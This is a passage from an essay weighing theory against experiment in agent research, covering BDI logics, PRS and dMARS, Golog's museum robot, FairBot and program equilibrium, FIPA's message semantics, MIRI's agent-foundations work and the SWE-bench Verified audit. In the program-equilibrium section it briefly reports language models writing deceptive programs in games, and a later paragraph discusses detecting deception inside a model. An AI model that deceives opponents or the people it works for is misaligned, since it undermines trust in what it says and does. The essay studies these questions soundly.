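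Bratman's conceptual work on intention led to an experiment. He argued that settled intentions help an agent with limited time, and four years later Kinny and Georgeff showed, at least in a toy world, when such intentions help and when they don't. They didn't need a logic of intention to do this. Logicians later used the results to define an ideal agent as one that deliberates exactly when deliberation would change its intentions. No program can simply follow this definition, because the agent would have to know the outcome of its deliberation before deciding whether to deliberate.

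### Did dMARS implement the logic?

The basic design of dMARS was older than the BDI logic it supposedly implemented. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes dMARS as a successor to PRS, which was running on a robot by 1987. Rao and Georgeff published their logic in 1991. They also write in the 1995 paper that theories and implementations of rational agents had developed "in parallel with little or no connection between them".

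The 1995 paper was an attempt to connect the two. It starts with an idealised program that follows the theory faithfully by repeating a loop:

1. Look at recent events and list the options.
2. Choose some of the options and add them to the intentions.
3. If an intended action is due, carry it out.
4. Record any new events.
5. Drop the desires and intentions that have succeeded or become impossible.

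The loop looks easy to program, but no computer can run it as defined. The agent's beliefs, desires and intentions include everything that follows from them, which is the problem of logical omniscience again, and Rao and Georgeff point out that the necessary proofs aren't computable. They therefore made three simplifications, which would have the following effects on the paper buyer:

- Its beliefs would be simple facts about the present, such as "four boxes are left". It could not store "supplier A or supplier B has paper", or "if A is closed, B is open".
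- Its ways of achieving things would be ready-made plans. For example, one plan might become active when the stock falls below five boxes, require that there is money left in the budget, and consist of comparing prices and placing an order.
- Its intentions would be the stack of plans it is carrying out.

Rao and Georgeff regard the stack as an efficient way to represent the intention-worlds in their logic. But PRS already had such a stack in 1987, four years before the logic, so its programmers can't have derived it from the logic.

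Their main application was OASIS, a system for managing arrivals at Sydney airport. It had one agent for each arriving aircraft and several others for jobs such as modelling the wind and choosing the landing order, with up to 70 or 80 agents running at once. By 1995 it was in trials with live radar data. In the theory, an aircraft agent has a belief-world for every possible wind speed, and each world branches into the speeds and heights at which the aircraft could fly. The agent's desire-worlds keep only the branches that meet the required arrival time, and its intention-worlds keep only the best of those, for instance the ones that use the least fuel.

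The agents in the actual program didn't do this. They stored only current beliefs, and their plans included only the most fuel-efficient routes, so in effect whoever wrote the plans had already ruled out the other options.

One idea from the theory did have a clear counterpart in OASIS. The agent that chose the landing order kept to it until all the aircraft had landed, or until it no longer believed the next one could arrive on time. A standard decision-theoretic program would have recalculated the whole order whenever the wind changed. Rao and Georgeff call the agent's behavior single-minded commitment, and they can express it as an axiom. But the idea that an agent should stick to its plans came from Bratman, and Kinny and Georgeff had tested it without the axiom.

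The programs were useful in practice, at least according to the people who built them. In a simulation of air combat, changing the pilots' tactics took two months when the rules were written in FORTRAN, and less than a day after the developers replaced those rules with plans. This benefit came from a convenient way of writing plans, so we can learn little about the logic from it.

Rao and Georgeff thought that people could also use the logic with a theorem prover to check beforehand how an agent would behave, although the prover would be too slow to control the agent. In this role the logic is only a specification. They contrast their approach with Michael Fisher's Concurrent MetateM, which turns a logic into a program much more literally by directly executing specifications written in temporal logic. They considered that method unsuitable when the environment changes about as fast as the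 system can calculate.

This all supports Edmonds, who objects that nobody had shown that the properties of the BDI logics were pivotal to dMARS. He thinks programmers used the logics only as "a sort of loose analogy". Even Dignum and Sonenberg concede that the BDI logics had shortcomings that made it impossible to build agents from them alone. The formal description of dMARS that they cite came after the program. In that 1998 paper, d'Inverno, Kinny and colleagues say that nobody had yet made a complete attempt to specify how real PRS systems behave. As a result, several systems claimed to follow the PRS model but differed from it in important ways.

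### From a program to a language and back

Anand Rao designed AgentSpeak(L) by abstracting from an implemented system, and published it in 1996. He explained that programmers couldn't use the BDI logics directly because it was too hard to prove things in them. AgentSpeak(L) has exact rules for what an agent does next, given its beliefs, plans and recent events. Rodrigo Machado and Rafael Bordini described a working interpreter in 2001, and Bordini and Jomi Hübner later developed Jason, a widely used platform for an extended version of the language.

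In this case, the formal language preceded the program that ran it by about five years. But the language was a tidied-up description of PRS, an existing system, so Rao already knew that the basic design worked. His formal work made the design easier to study and to reimplement.

Herzig, Lorini and colleagues (2017) reviewed the field thirty years after Bratman's book, in *BDI logics for BDI architectures*, and concluded that the practical and formal approaches "evolved separately and neither fertilized the other". This seems right about the logics of Cohen and Levesque and of Rao and Georgeff, but it is too sweeping if the rules of AgentSpeak(L) count as formal work. Herzig and colleagues also found that no logical account of intention was yet generally accepted, and they recommended closer links with research on planning and on how agents revise their beliefs, two areas where people have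 long written programs.

*Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) still lists Jason among the field's long-standing systems, but agents built on language models work quite differently. If someone tells a traditional agent that a supplier has closed, it can store this as a belief and use it from then on. A language model can use the fact during the same conversation, but its trained knowledge doesn't change. Developers therefore add a separate memory, which brings back something like the database in PRS. They may have taken the idea from the older systems or arrived at it after noticing that their agents kept forgetting things.

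### KARO and 3APL

Bernd van Linder set out KARO in his 1996 thesis at Utrecht. The name stands for knowledge, abilities, results and opportunities. If the paper buyer has the password it needs, it has the ability to place an order, but it has no opportunity while the supplier's website is down. In KARO, an agent can achieve a result through an action if it knows that it has the ability and opportunity to perform the action, and that the action would have that result.

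Dignum and Sonenberg describe KARO as a kind of reaction to the inadequacies of BDI logic, and 3APL as directly based on KARO. A first version of 3APL was running and available online when they wrote their reply. That would put about six years between the logic and the program. It would also mean that the faults of a theory people couldn't implement led to an implementable theory.

However, 3APL's designers saw a larger gap between the logics and the language. In 2000, Koen Hindriks and colleagues called linking agent logics to agent programming a long-standing problem. They thought it existed mainly because languages such as 3APL and AgentSpeak(L) had no declarative goals, which describe a state for the agent to bring about. A goal in 3APL was more like a list of things to do.

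Suppose the paper buyer has "order twenty boxes" on its list, and another branch of the company then sends it twenty boxes for free. The item is still on the list, so the agent orders twenty more unless somebody has written a rule for this case. If its goal is instead "have at least twenty boxes in the storeroom", it can check the stock and see that the goal is already met.

Hindriks and colleagues designed a language called GOAL to include goals of this kind. This is better evidence for the value of the logic than the claim about 3APL, because we can name the feature that the theory contributed. Comparing the language with the logics showed that this feature was missing, and the designers added it. Programmers could probably have discovered the gap through practice, but according to the published explanation, these designers learned of it from the logics.

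### From the situation calculus to a museum guide

John McCarthy proposed the situation calculus in 1963. It describes the world as a series of situations, each the result of performing an action in the one before. By 1969 Cordell Green had written a program that used it to make plans by proving theorems. But these proofs were slow to find and the method ran into the frame problem, so the STRIPS planner, designed soon afterward, used a simpler method.

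In 1991 Raymond Reiter combined several earlier ideas into a neat way of writing the axioms. For each fact, the programmer lists all the actions that can make it true or false. The fact is then true after an action in exactly two cases:

- The action made it true.
- It was already true, and the action didn't make it false.

The loaded-gun problem, which caused so much trouble for circumscription, can be solved by listing every action that changes whether the gun is loaded. Only loading makes "the gun is loaded" true, and only shooting or unloading makes it false, so a loaded gun must still be loaded after a wait. But the programmer has to write this list in advance, which McCarthy's more general rule was meant to avoid.

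Hector Levesque, Reiter and their colleagues in Toronto based the programming language Golog on these axioms. A Golog program can leave some choices open, and the interpreter uses the axioms to find a sequence of actions that is possible. A program for a tour guide could be as short as this:

1. While there are exhibits that visitors have asked to see, choose one of them, go there and explain it.
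2. When there are none left, return to the starting point.

In 1997 a robot called RHINO guided visitors around the Deutsches Museum in Bonn for six days, using Golog for high-level control. The team that built it reported that RHINO operated for 47 hours and travelled more than 18 kilometres. Another program, GOLEX, translated each Golog action into instructions for the robot and checked whether the action succeeded.

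Golog had a fairly small part in this success. The hardest problems were finding the robot's position in a crowded building and not hitting anyone, and the team solved these with probabilistic methods unrelated to the situation calculus. A short program in an ordinary language could probably have chosen the exhibits. But unlike the stack in PRS, the Golog interpreter did come from the theory, because it uses the axioms to work out what the robot can do next. ConGolog, which Dignum and Sonenberg mention, extends the language to processes that run at the same time.

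### Programs that read each other's code

Program equilibrium is a clearer case of theory coming first. Imagine that two paper sellers each let a program set their price for the next month. A program can cooperate by keeping its price up, or defect by undercutting the other. If both cooperate, each seller earns 3. If both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, that seller earns 5 and the other earns nothing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side earns more by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. (The office buying the paper would of course prefer a price war.)

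Now suppose each program can read the other's code before it chooses. A programmer could write "cooperate if the other program's text is identical to mine, and defect otherwise". If both sellers use this program, neither can gain by switching to another, because the other side would then defect. Moshe Tennenholtz used this idea in 2004 to define program equilibrium, in which no player can do better by submitting a different program. Comparing text is fragile, though, because one extra space in either program would make both defect.

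In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Mihaly Barasz and colleagues replaced the comparison with a search for a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No program can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements, because FairBot then cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

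It isn't obvious what two copies of FairBot will do. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so we might expect them to wait for each other forever, or to find no proof and defect. In fact they cooperate. Let *C* be the statement "FairBot cooperates with its copy". The argument has five steps, and the first four use only reasoning that FairBot's own proof system can carry out:

1. Construct a sentence *S* that means "if *S* is provable, then *C* is true". Logicians have known how to construct sentences that refer to themselves in this way since Gödel.
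2. If *S* is provable, then the system can also prove that *S* is provable. Together with *S* itself, this gives a proof of *C*. So if *S* is provable, *C* is provable.
3. If *C* is provable, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, because that is how its code works. So if *C* is provable, *C* is true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together show that if *S* is provable, *C* is true. But this is exactly what *S* means, so we have just proved *S*.
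5. Since *S* is provable, step 2 tells us that *C* is provable too. Both copies find the proof and cooperate.

This applies a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement *C*, if a suitable system can prove "if *C* is provable, then *C* is true", it can prove *C*. Two versions of FairBot will cooperate even if they are written in completely different ways, unlike programs that compare text.

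The 2014 version of FairBot can search for a proof indefinitely, so nobody can run it exactly as defined. But the statements involved are simple enough in structure for another program to calculate the result of a match, and the researchers wrote that program. Andrew Critch later proved a similar result for programs with a limited search.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that is easier to run and doesn't need proofs. With a small probability, say 5 per cent, it cooperates. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, they simulate each other in a chain that continues with probability 0.95 at each step. The average chain has 1/0.05 = 20 steps and ends with a program that cooperates. All the others copy it, so both players cooperate.

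By 2025, researchers could give this kind of game to language models, which can write programs and read those of their opponents. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner tested how well models could predict what a given program would do. They also had the models write programs and adapt them over repeated games. The models produced some programs that cooperated, others designed only to get the highest payoff, and some that were deceptive.

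So people can now build the situation that Tennenholtz defined in 2004. But the experiment doesn't show that language models would have discovered these strategies without the theory, since their training data probably included papers and forum posts about it. Cooperation between two programs also doesn't show that either analysed the other's behaviour. Researchers could check this by renaming the variables in one program. This would stop a program that compares text from cooperating, but shouldn't affect one that analyses behaviour.

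### What the dates can show

The table gives the dates for these cases. The lag is the time from the theory to the first program.

| Theory | First program | Test or trial | Lag | How the program is related to the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bratman on intention, 1987 | PRS, 1987 | Flakey, 1987 | none | Resembled it, with some likely influence |
| Bratman on intention, 1987 | Tileworld agent, 1990 | Tileworld, 1990 and 1991 | 3 years | Derived |
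| BDI logic, 1991 | PRS, 1987 | OASIS, by 1995 | −4 years | The program came first |
| AgentSpeak(L), 1996 | Interpreter, 2001 | Simulated agents, 2001 | 5 years | Derived, but the language came from PRS |
| KARO, 1996 | 3APL, by about 2002 | – | about 6 years | Partly derived |
| Situation calculus, 1963 | Green's planner, 1969 | RHINO, 1997 | 6 years | Derived |
| Reiter's axioms, 1991 | Golog, by 1997 | RHINO, 1997 | at most 6 years | Derived |
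| FairBot, 2014 | Program that calculates matches, 2014 | Related games with language models, 2025 | none | Derived |

The lag between theory and working system depends heavily on which theory we count from. RHINO came 34 years after the situation calculus but only six years after Reiter's axioms. These dates are consistent both with a supporter's argument that McCarthy's idea eventually led to a museum guide and with a critic's argument that it was of little use to robots until somebody solved the frame problem.

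Most programs derived from a theory came from one that was already close to a procedure. Reiter's axioms specify how to update each fact after an action, and FairBot's definition is itself a program, although it needs an unlimited search. The BDI logic describes which attitudes are compatible but gives no method for arriving at them. This may help explain why programmers took so little from it, but there are too few cases to be sure.

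These cases show that people can derive a working system from a theory that came first. But like the famous examples of Turing and Einstein, they are in the table mainly because somebody remembered them, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

A table like this also over-represents short lags, because it can include a 2015 theory that was implemented in 2018 but not one that will be implemented in 2045. The average lag is therefore likely to underestimate how long theorists should expect to wait.

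To estimate how often theories led to working systems, researchers could take every paper that introduced a formalism at one of the agent workshops of the 1990s, including those nobody cited again, and find out what happened to each over the next twenty years. They would also have to read the code of the later programs, or at least detailed descriptions of it, because programmers can call a stack "intentions" whether or not they took the idea from a theory.

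## Does theory without tests lead a field astray?

A theory that never leads to a working system may cost a field nothing except its author's time. Edmonds suspected worse. He argued that premature "armchair theorising" had impeded useful theory in the past, and he thought the same was happening in research on agents. There are at least three ways it could happen:

- People waste effort on a theory when they could be doing something more useful.
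- The theory's concepts lead people to overlook evidence that would have corrected it.
- A community adopts the theory as a standard before anyone can check who is following it.

A theory can also fail without doing any of these things. People try a reasonable idea, find that it doesn't work, and move on.

### Common sense before programs

In 1978 Patrick Hayes, then at the University of Essex, circulated his "Naive Physics Manifesto", which proposed that researchers write down what ordinary people know about the physical world, in first-order logic, before writing any programs to use it. For example, anyone who understands why gardeners tie a delicate plant to a stake also knows what will happen if the string is tied only to the plant. Hayes wanted axioms from which such answers would follow, covering the whole range of everyday physics in reasonable detail. A committee would divide up the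 work, with one member formalising liquids, another shapes, and so on, and would meet occasionally to fit the parts together.

He had a good reason for putting off the programs. Programmers simplify the knowledge they give a program so that it runs in a reasonable time. If the program then works, they may conclude that the simplified knowledge is more or less correct, when it only happens to be good enough for the cases they tried.

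The manifesto inspired a small community, and Drew McDermott of Yale was part of it. Reichgelt (1987) lists him among the "logicists", along with Hayes and John McCarthy. But in the same year, McDermott (1987), in *A critique of pure reason*, withdrew his support. The main argument goes roughly like this:

1. We want to write down what a program must know before we write the program.
2. To check what we have written, we need to know which conclusions follow from it.
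3. Logic tells us which conclusions follow by deduction.
4. But few interesting inferences are deductions. We see an empty soda cup and infer what emptied it, although the cup alone doesn't prove anything.
5. So for most inferences, we can't check the axioms without also describing the process of reasoning, and describing that process in detail is programming.

One possible solution was to add a second theory specifying how the program should use the facts in the first. McDermott objected that there is nothing general to say about such theories and that describing any particular one would take far too long. If they can be arbitrarily powerful, writing one is just programming.

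The journal printed the paper together with several replies. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, accepts that deduction is a poor account of thinking. Two agents with the same beliefs may draw very different conclusions, because reasoning takes effort and they want different things. The paper buyer could deduce endless true statements from its suppliers' price lists, and nearly all would be useless. But Doyle thinks McDermott gave up too much. He argues that we can still start by writing down what an agent believes, as long as we include its preferences and plans, and that we can't learn what we are trying to build from programming alone.

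Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, complain that McDermott didn't go far enough. They worked at Xerox PARC and had experience with expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge. Much of that knowledge isn't in any textbook, because it seems too obvious to the specialist to mention. Developers find it by building a program, letting the specialist watch it do something stupid, and asking what knowledge it lacks. Bobrow and Stefik therefore recommend a cycle of writing, testing and revising, and call writing the knowledge down without testing it a retreat to "Aristotelian science at its worst".

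McCarthy agreed with part of McDermott's criticism. In his unpublished *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), he wrote that Hayes's manifesto was on the wrong track, because describing everything as regions of space and time makes simple reasoning unnecessarily complicated. But he blamed Hayes's choice of formalism and still considered logic "the only game in town". He reported that his group had found two solutions to the loaded-gun problem within months, and said that anyone who wanted to beat the logicists would need something much better.

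Another file from McCarthy's directory, *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), contains the best answer to the fourth step. Someone who has never studied geometry can infer from a picture that a triangle with equal sides also has equal angles. Once mathematicians had developed deductive geometry, people could also prove it. So whether we can treat an inference as a deduction depends partly on whether anyone has developed the theory yet, and for the soda cup, it may be that no one has.

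This is a reasonable point, but the same file adds that such theories usually take many years of painfully slow progress, which would be consistent with almost any lack of results. The argument may justify letting a few people continue, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether they should stop.

### How much harm did the manifesto do?

Hayes's committee never met. Twenty years later, it was hard to name more than a dozen researchers who had done the kind of work on physical reasoning that he wanted. If a dozen people had each spent five years on it, the total would have been 60 person-years, a small part of the whole field's work over those two decades. Most qualitative physics researchers wrote algorithms instead.

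A better argument is that the manifesto's central concept made evidence hard to use. "Naive physics" was supposed to be what ordinary people believe, but it was unclear which people, and what counted as believing something. Hayes once spent two hours debating whether a picture hanging on a wall is *in* the room. No observation could have settled this, because nothing depended on the answer. McCarthy had told him in 1978 that the lack of criteria for success might be one reason so few people worked on formalising common sense.

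Researchers later found a way to fix this without first writing a program. They chose a small range of situations, such as cutting solid objects, and collected inferences that were physically correct and that almost everyone would find obvious. A theory then had to justify those inferences. For example, a theory has to count a picture as being in the room to infer what a burglar takes by emptying it, but not to infer how many objects are standing on the floor. In 1998 three researchers separately published theories of how to crack an egg into a bowl, so people could compare different solutions to the same problem.

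Language models now answer many questions of this kind without anyone having to write the axioms. This counts against Hayes's plan as a way of building machines with common sense. It also counts against Bobrow and Stefik's alternative, since developers didn't add most of this knowledge piece by piece while a specialist corrected the program. Both sides expected people to supply the knowledge by hand, and repeated tests of expert systems didn't show that this was unnecessary.

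### A standard that nobody could check

In the 1990s, agents written by different companies usually couldn't communicate with each other. An early common language, KQML, had split into dialects, and many people blamed the lack of exact definitions. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an industry body, therefore adopted a language that was based closely on one from France Télécom and defined its messages in logic.

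These definitions belonged to the same family of theories as the BDI logics. To inform another agent of something, an agent had to believe it, intend the other agent to believe it too, and not think the other agent already did. FIPA didn't require agents to use every kind of message, but an agent that used one had to follow its definition.

Suppose the office's paper buyer asks two suppliers about their stock. Both reply that they have twenty boxes, but neither has any:

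| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Message | "We have twenty boxes" | "We have twenty boxes" |
| Boxes in the warehouse | 0 | 0 |
| Boxes in the program's records | 20 | 0 |
| Does it believe what it said? | Yes | No |

A's program is honestly mistaken because somebody has stolen A's boxes, while B's program is lying. Only B has violated the standard, but the buyer sees the same message from both and later receives no paper from either. No test based on what the buyer can observe will tell them apart.

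Access to the code would help less than we might expect. Munindar Singh asked in 1998 how anyone could determine whether a program believes that it is raining. If the program has to store that statement in a list called "beliefs", most practical programs don't believe anything. Two programs with identical lists may also act differently because of the rest of their code. If no such list is required, developers can attribute any beliefs they like to their programs. Singh pointed out that a developer could then establish compliance by commenting in the code that the program is correct.

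Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, formally stated the problem of whether an independent observer could determine if a program respects the meaning of the messages it sends. *Speech-Act Based Communication in Agent Programming* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2007) summarises the criticism that definitions based on mental states make this impossible in general.

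"In general" leaves room for special cases. Huget and Wooldridge (2004) used a model checker to test whether agents followed such definitions. Their agents were written in MABLE, a BDI programming language, so it was clear what counted as a belief. This method could help a company check its own program, but it doesn't help the office, which can't inspect its suppliers' code.

Singh also noticed that the France Télécom language ruled out some ordinary messages. At the end of a negotiation, an agent might want to say, "Okay, so the price is $5." But the language doesn't let the agent inform the other of the price if it believes the other has already agreed. Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. At an auction, someone who makes the winning bid owes the money, whether or not they intended to pay. If a supplier's message commits it to having twenty boxes, both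 A and B have broken their commitments, and the buyer can show this from the messages and the missing delivery without knowing which of them lied.

This is a clear example of a standard adopted too early. The mental definitions also drew attention away from the public record of messages, which was the evidence people had. Yet the critics found the problem by analysis, about a year after FIPA published its first specification. A trial in which two programs exchanged messages would probably have looked like a success, because it is easy to check that a message has the right form.

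Many researchers switched to definitions based on commitments, but FIPA kept the ones based on mental states when it finalised its standard in 2002. It's hard to say how much damage this did. Developers could use the message format and ignore the official definitions, in which case the main harm was that "FIPA-compliant" meant less than it appeared to.

### Did BDI logics hold agent research back?

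Edmonds says that the BDI logics became popular without much evidence that they helped anyone solve a real problem. He thinks people were attracted by the vision of agent-based software that came with them. As a result, many authors made their papers look as if they were about BDI agents when they weren't. He leaves readers to decide whether this was harmless background noise or wasted the time of many researchers across the world, and admits that nobody will ever be able to prove conclusively which view is right.

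Dignum and Sonenberg answer that the BDI logic may have dominated agent theory for years but never impeded further work. Some researchers reacted to its faults by developing better logics, and many others built agent platforms that had nothing to do with BDI theory. Dignum and Sonenberg think the number of different platforms is enough to refute the charge that the logic impeded the field.

The existence of rival approaches refutes only part of the charge that untested theory leads a field astray. It shows that researchers were free to do something else, so BDI logics can't have blocked the whole field. But the people who worked on those logics may still have wasted their time. Suppose 100 people were working on agents, and 20 of them spent five years on BDI logics that nobody used. That would be 100 person-years spent on unused logics, even if the other 80 people made excellent progress.

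Dignum and Sonenberg also mention that many platforms were only vaguely based on BDI theory. This supports their view that the theory didn't constrain programmers, but it is also what Edmonds complained about. If "BDI" could describe almost any program with a list of plans, people could learn very little about the logic from the success of a program with that label. Readers could easily have credited the logic for work it had not influenced, as even well-informed people did with dMARS.

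Edmonds's claim about wasted time is therefore plausible, although nobody has measured it. The stronger claim, that the logics impeded the whole field, seems unlikely. No funder or standards body made everyone use them, and researchers who disliked them could publish other work. The main exception is FIPA's language, which made a theory of this kind part of a standard for other people's programs.

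### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Agent foundations is a more recent test. MIRI published its agenda in 2014. Two years later Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, asked its technical advisers and outside academics to review some of MIRI's papers. Open Philanthropy said it had strong reservations about the research, and compared the reviewed work to what one intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because few other people were working on the problem.

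In September 2016, MIRI published its best-known result, a method by Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The method, called logical induction, is a new approach to the problem of logical omniscience.

The method works like a betting market. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if the trillionth digit of pi is 7. Before anyone has calculated the digit, a sensible price is about ten cents. Simple programs act as traders, and the method adjusts its prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices did not reflect a pattern that such a trader could detect, the trader could keep making money from it. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a program can set prices this way, although theirs is much too slow for practical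 use.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a further $3.75 million over three years. One of its reasons was a very positive review of this result by a respected machine-learning researcher. So a theorem, without any experiment, greatly improved the funder's opinion of the institute within a year. The review was evidence that the work was good research, but it couldn't show that the work would make AI safer.

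Around the same time, MIRI shifted much of its effort to new research that involved more programming, and in 2018 it announced that it would keep most results private by default because they might help people build dangerous AI faster. In December 2020 it reported that this research had largely failed and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in the work to make it their main focus. In January 2024 it announced that it would now prioritize policy first, communication second and research third, because it thought technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its agent-foundations team left later that year to continue independently.

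In 2025 and 2026, agent foundations consists mostly of independent researchers, small groups such as Dovetail, and academics who work on related questions such as shutdown. They have produced some new theorems and a few designs that people have tested in toy worlds. They still have no accepted definition of an agent, and nobody has used their theory to make an advanced AI system safe.

We can't conclude from MIRI's history that doing theory first was the mistake. MIRI called its more practical research a failure, and its most admired result was pure mathematics. Because the failed work was private, outsiders can't tell whether the ideas were bad or MIRI carried them out badly. They also couldn't point out mistakes along the way, which was the benefit Dignum and Sonenberg expected from early publication.

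The money and people might have achieved more elsewhere. MIRI's low opinion of experiments on the AI systems of 2014 may have led some of its supporters to pay too little attention to neural networks. But it didn't prevent others from studying them, and no developer had to follow MIRI's definitions. MIRI also changed course several times and said so publicly, which suggests it wasn't ignoring the evidence.

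### Experiments that measured the wrong thing

Experiments can also mislead a field if people are confused about what they measure. A recent example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. An AI system reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change is correct. OpenAI introduced this version in 2024, after human programmers screened the original set for unfair problems. It became one of the main ways to compare how well AI systems write code.

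In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems (27.6 per cent of the set) that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4 per cent) had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. In about 36 per cent of the audited problems, the tests demanded details of the solution that the description didn't mention. In about 19 per cent, they checked for features nobody had asked for.

Suppose the description calls for a function that adds up the month's spending on paper. The original programmer called it "month_total", and the hidden tests use that name, so a model that writes a correct function called "total_for_month" fails.

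The figure of 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems that models tended to fail, and a faulty test is one reason for failing. Even if all the other problems were sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16.4 per cent of the 500. A model that always wrote correct code but never guessed the hidden details could then score as low as 83.6 per cent.

The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the original solution will use the right name without being a better programmer. So faulty tests made scores too low, memory made them too high, and we can't tell from a score alone how much each contributed. An increase from 80 to 85 per cent might mean that a model remembers more. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

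Fixing this took conceptual analysis of the experiment itself. Somebody had to ask what "correct" meant, read the tests and compare them with the descriptions. Running more models on the same problems wouldn't have fixed it, but the earlier runs did help, because the auditors used the models' repeated failures to decide where to look.

The same difficulty affects attempts to look inside a model for signs that it is deceiving someone. Researchers may find a part of a neural network that becomes active whenever deception occurs in a story. The model could use that part to deceive people, or it might use it to recognise that somebody else is lying. Researchers must define deception before they can design an experiment that distinguishes the two. Hayes's warning about programs that happen to work also applies here.

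These examples give Edmonds's opponents a good reason to value analysis, but they don't justify leaving a theory untested. People found the flaws in SWE-bench Verified within about eighteen months because anyone could read the problems and run them. A mistaken definition of intention can last longer if nothing fails when people use it.

### How to tell harm from ordinary failure

To find out whether a theory wasted effort, we need to know what the same people would otherwise have done. One could compare a sample of papers on BDI logics from 1995 to 2005 with papers the same people wrote on other subjects in those years. Judges would record whether anyone outside the authors' circle had used a result from each paper within ten years. If the share was 8 per cent for the logic papers and 10 per cent for the others, BDI logic would look like ordinary research, most of which goes unused. If the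 shares were 2 and 20 per cent, Edmonds would have a strong case. The judges would have to ignore citations, because authors often cited the BDI logics without relying on them.

To tell whether a field overlooked evidence, we can find when someone published a serious objection and see how the theory's supporters responded. After Hanks and McDermott published the loaded-gun problem, McCarthy's group accepted it as a problem and proposed solutions within months, which is how people respond to an ordinary failure. FIPA still had the same kind of definitions four years after Singh and Wooldridge published their criticism, which looks more like harm.

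The best evidence about standards would be a list of disputes between companies whose agents had failed to work together. If the FIPA definitions rarely helped decide which side was at fault, and rules based on public commitments usually did, we could estimate how much harm the choice of definitions had done. If companies settled nearly all the disputes by checking the format of the messages, the definitions would have been useless but would have done little harm.

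These tests are harder to apply to agent foundations, because its researchers may need decades and can always say that the theory isn't ready. They could make the tests easier to apply by stating in advance what they expect to achieve and when. For instance, a group might predict in 2026 that by 2029 it will have a definition of an agent that gives sensible answers for a thermostat, a chess program, a company and a language model. It might also predict that it will then use the definition to predict something about the language model that other researchers don't expect. Missing the target and explaining what it had learned would be an ordinary failure, but if the group kept moving the date while asking for more people and money, its funders would have good reason to think the work was doing harm.
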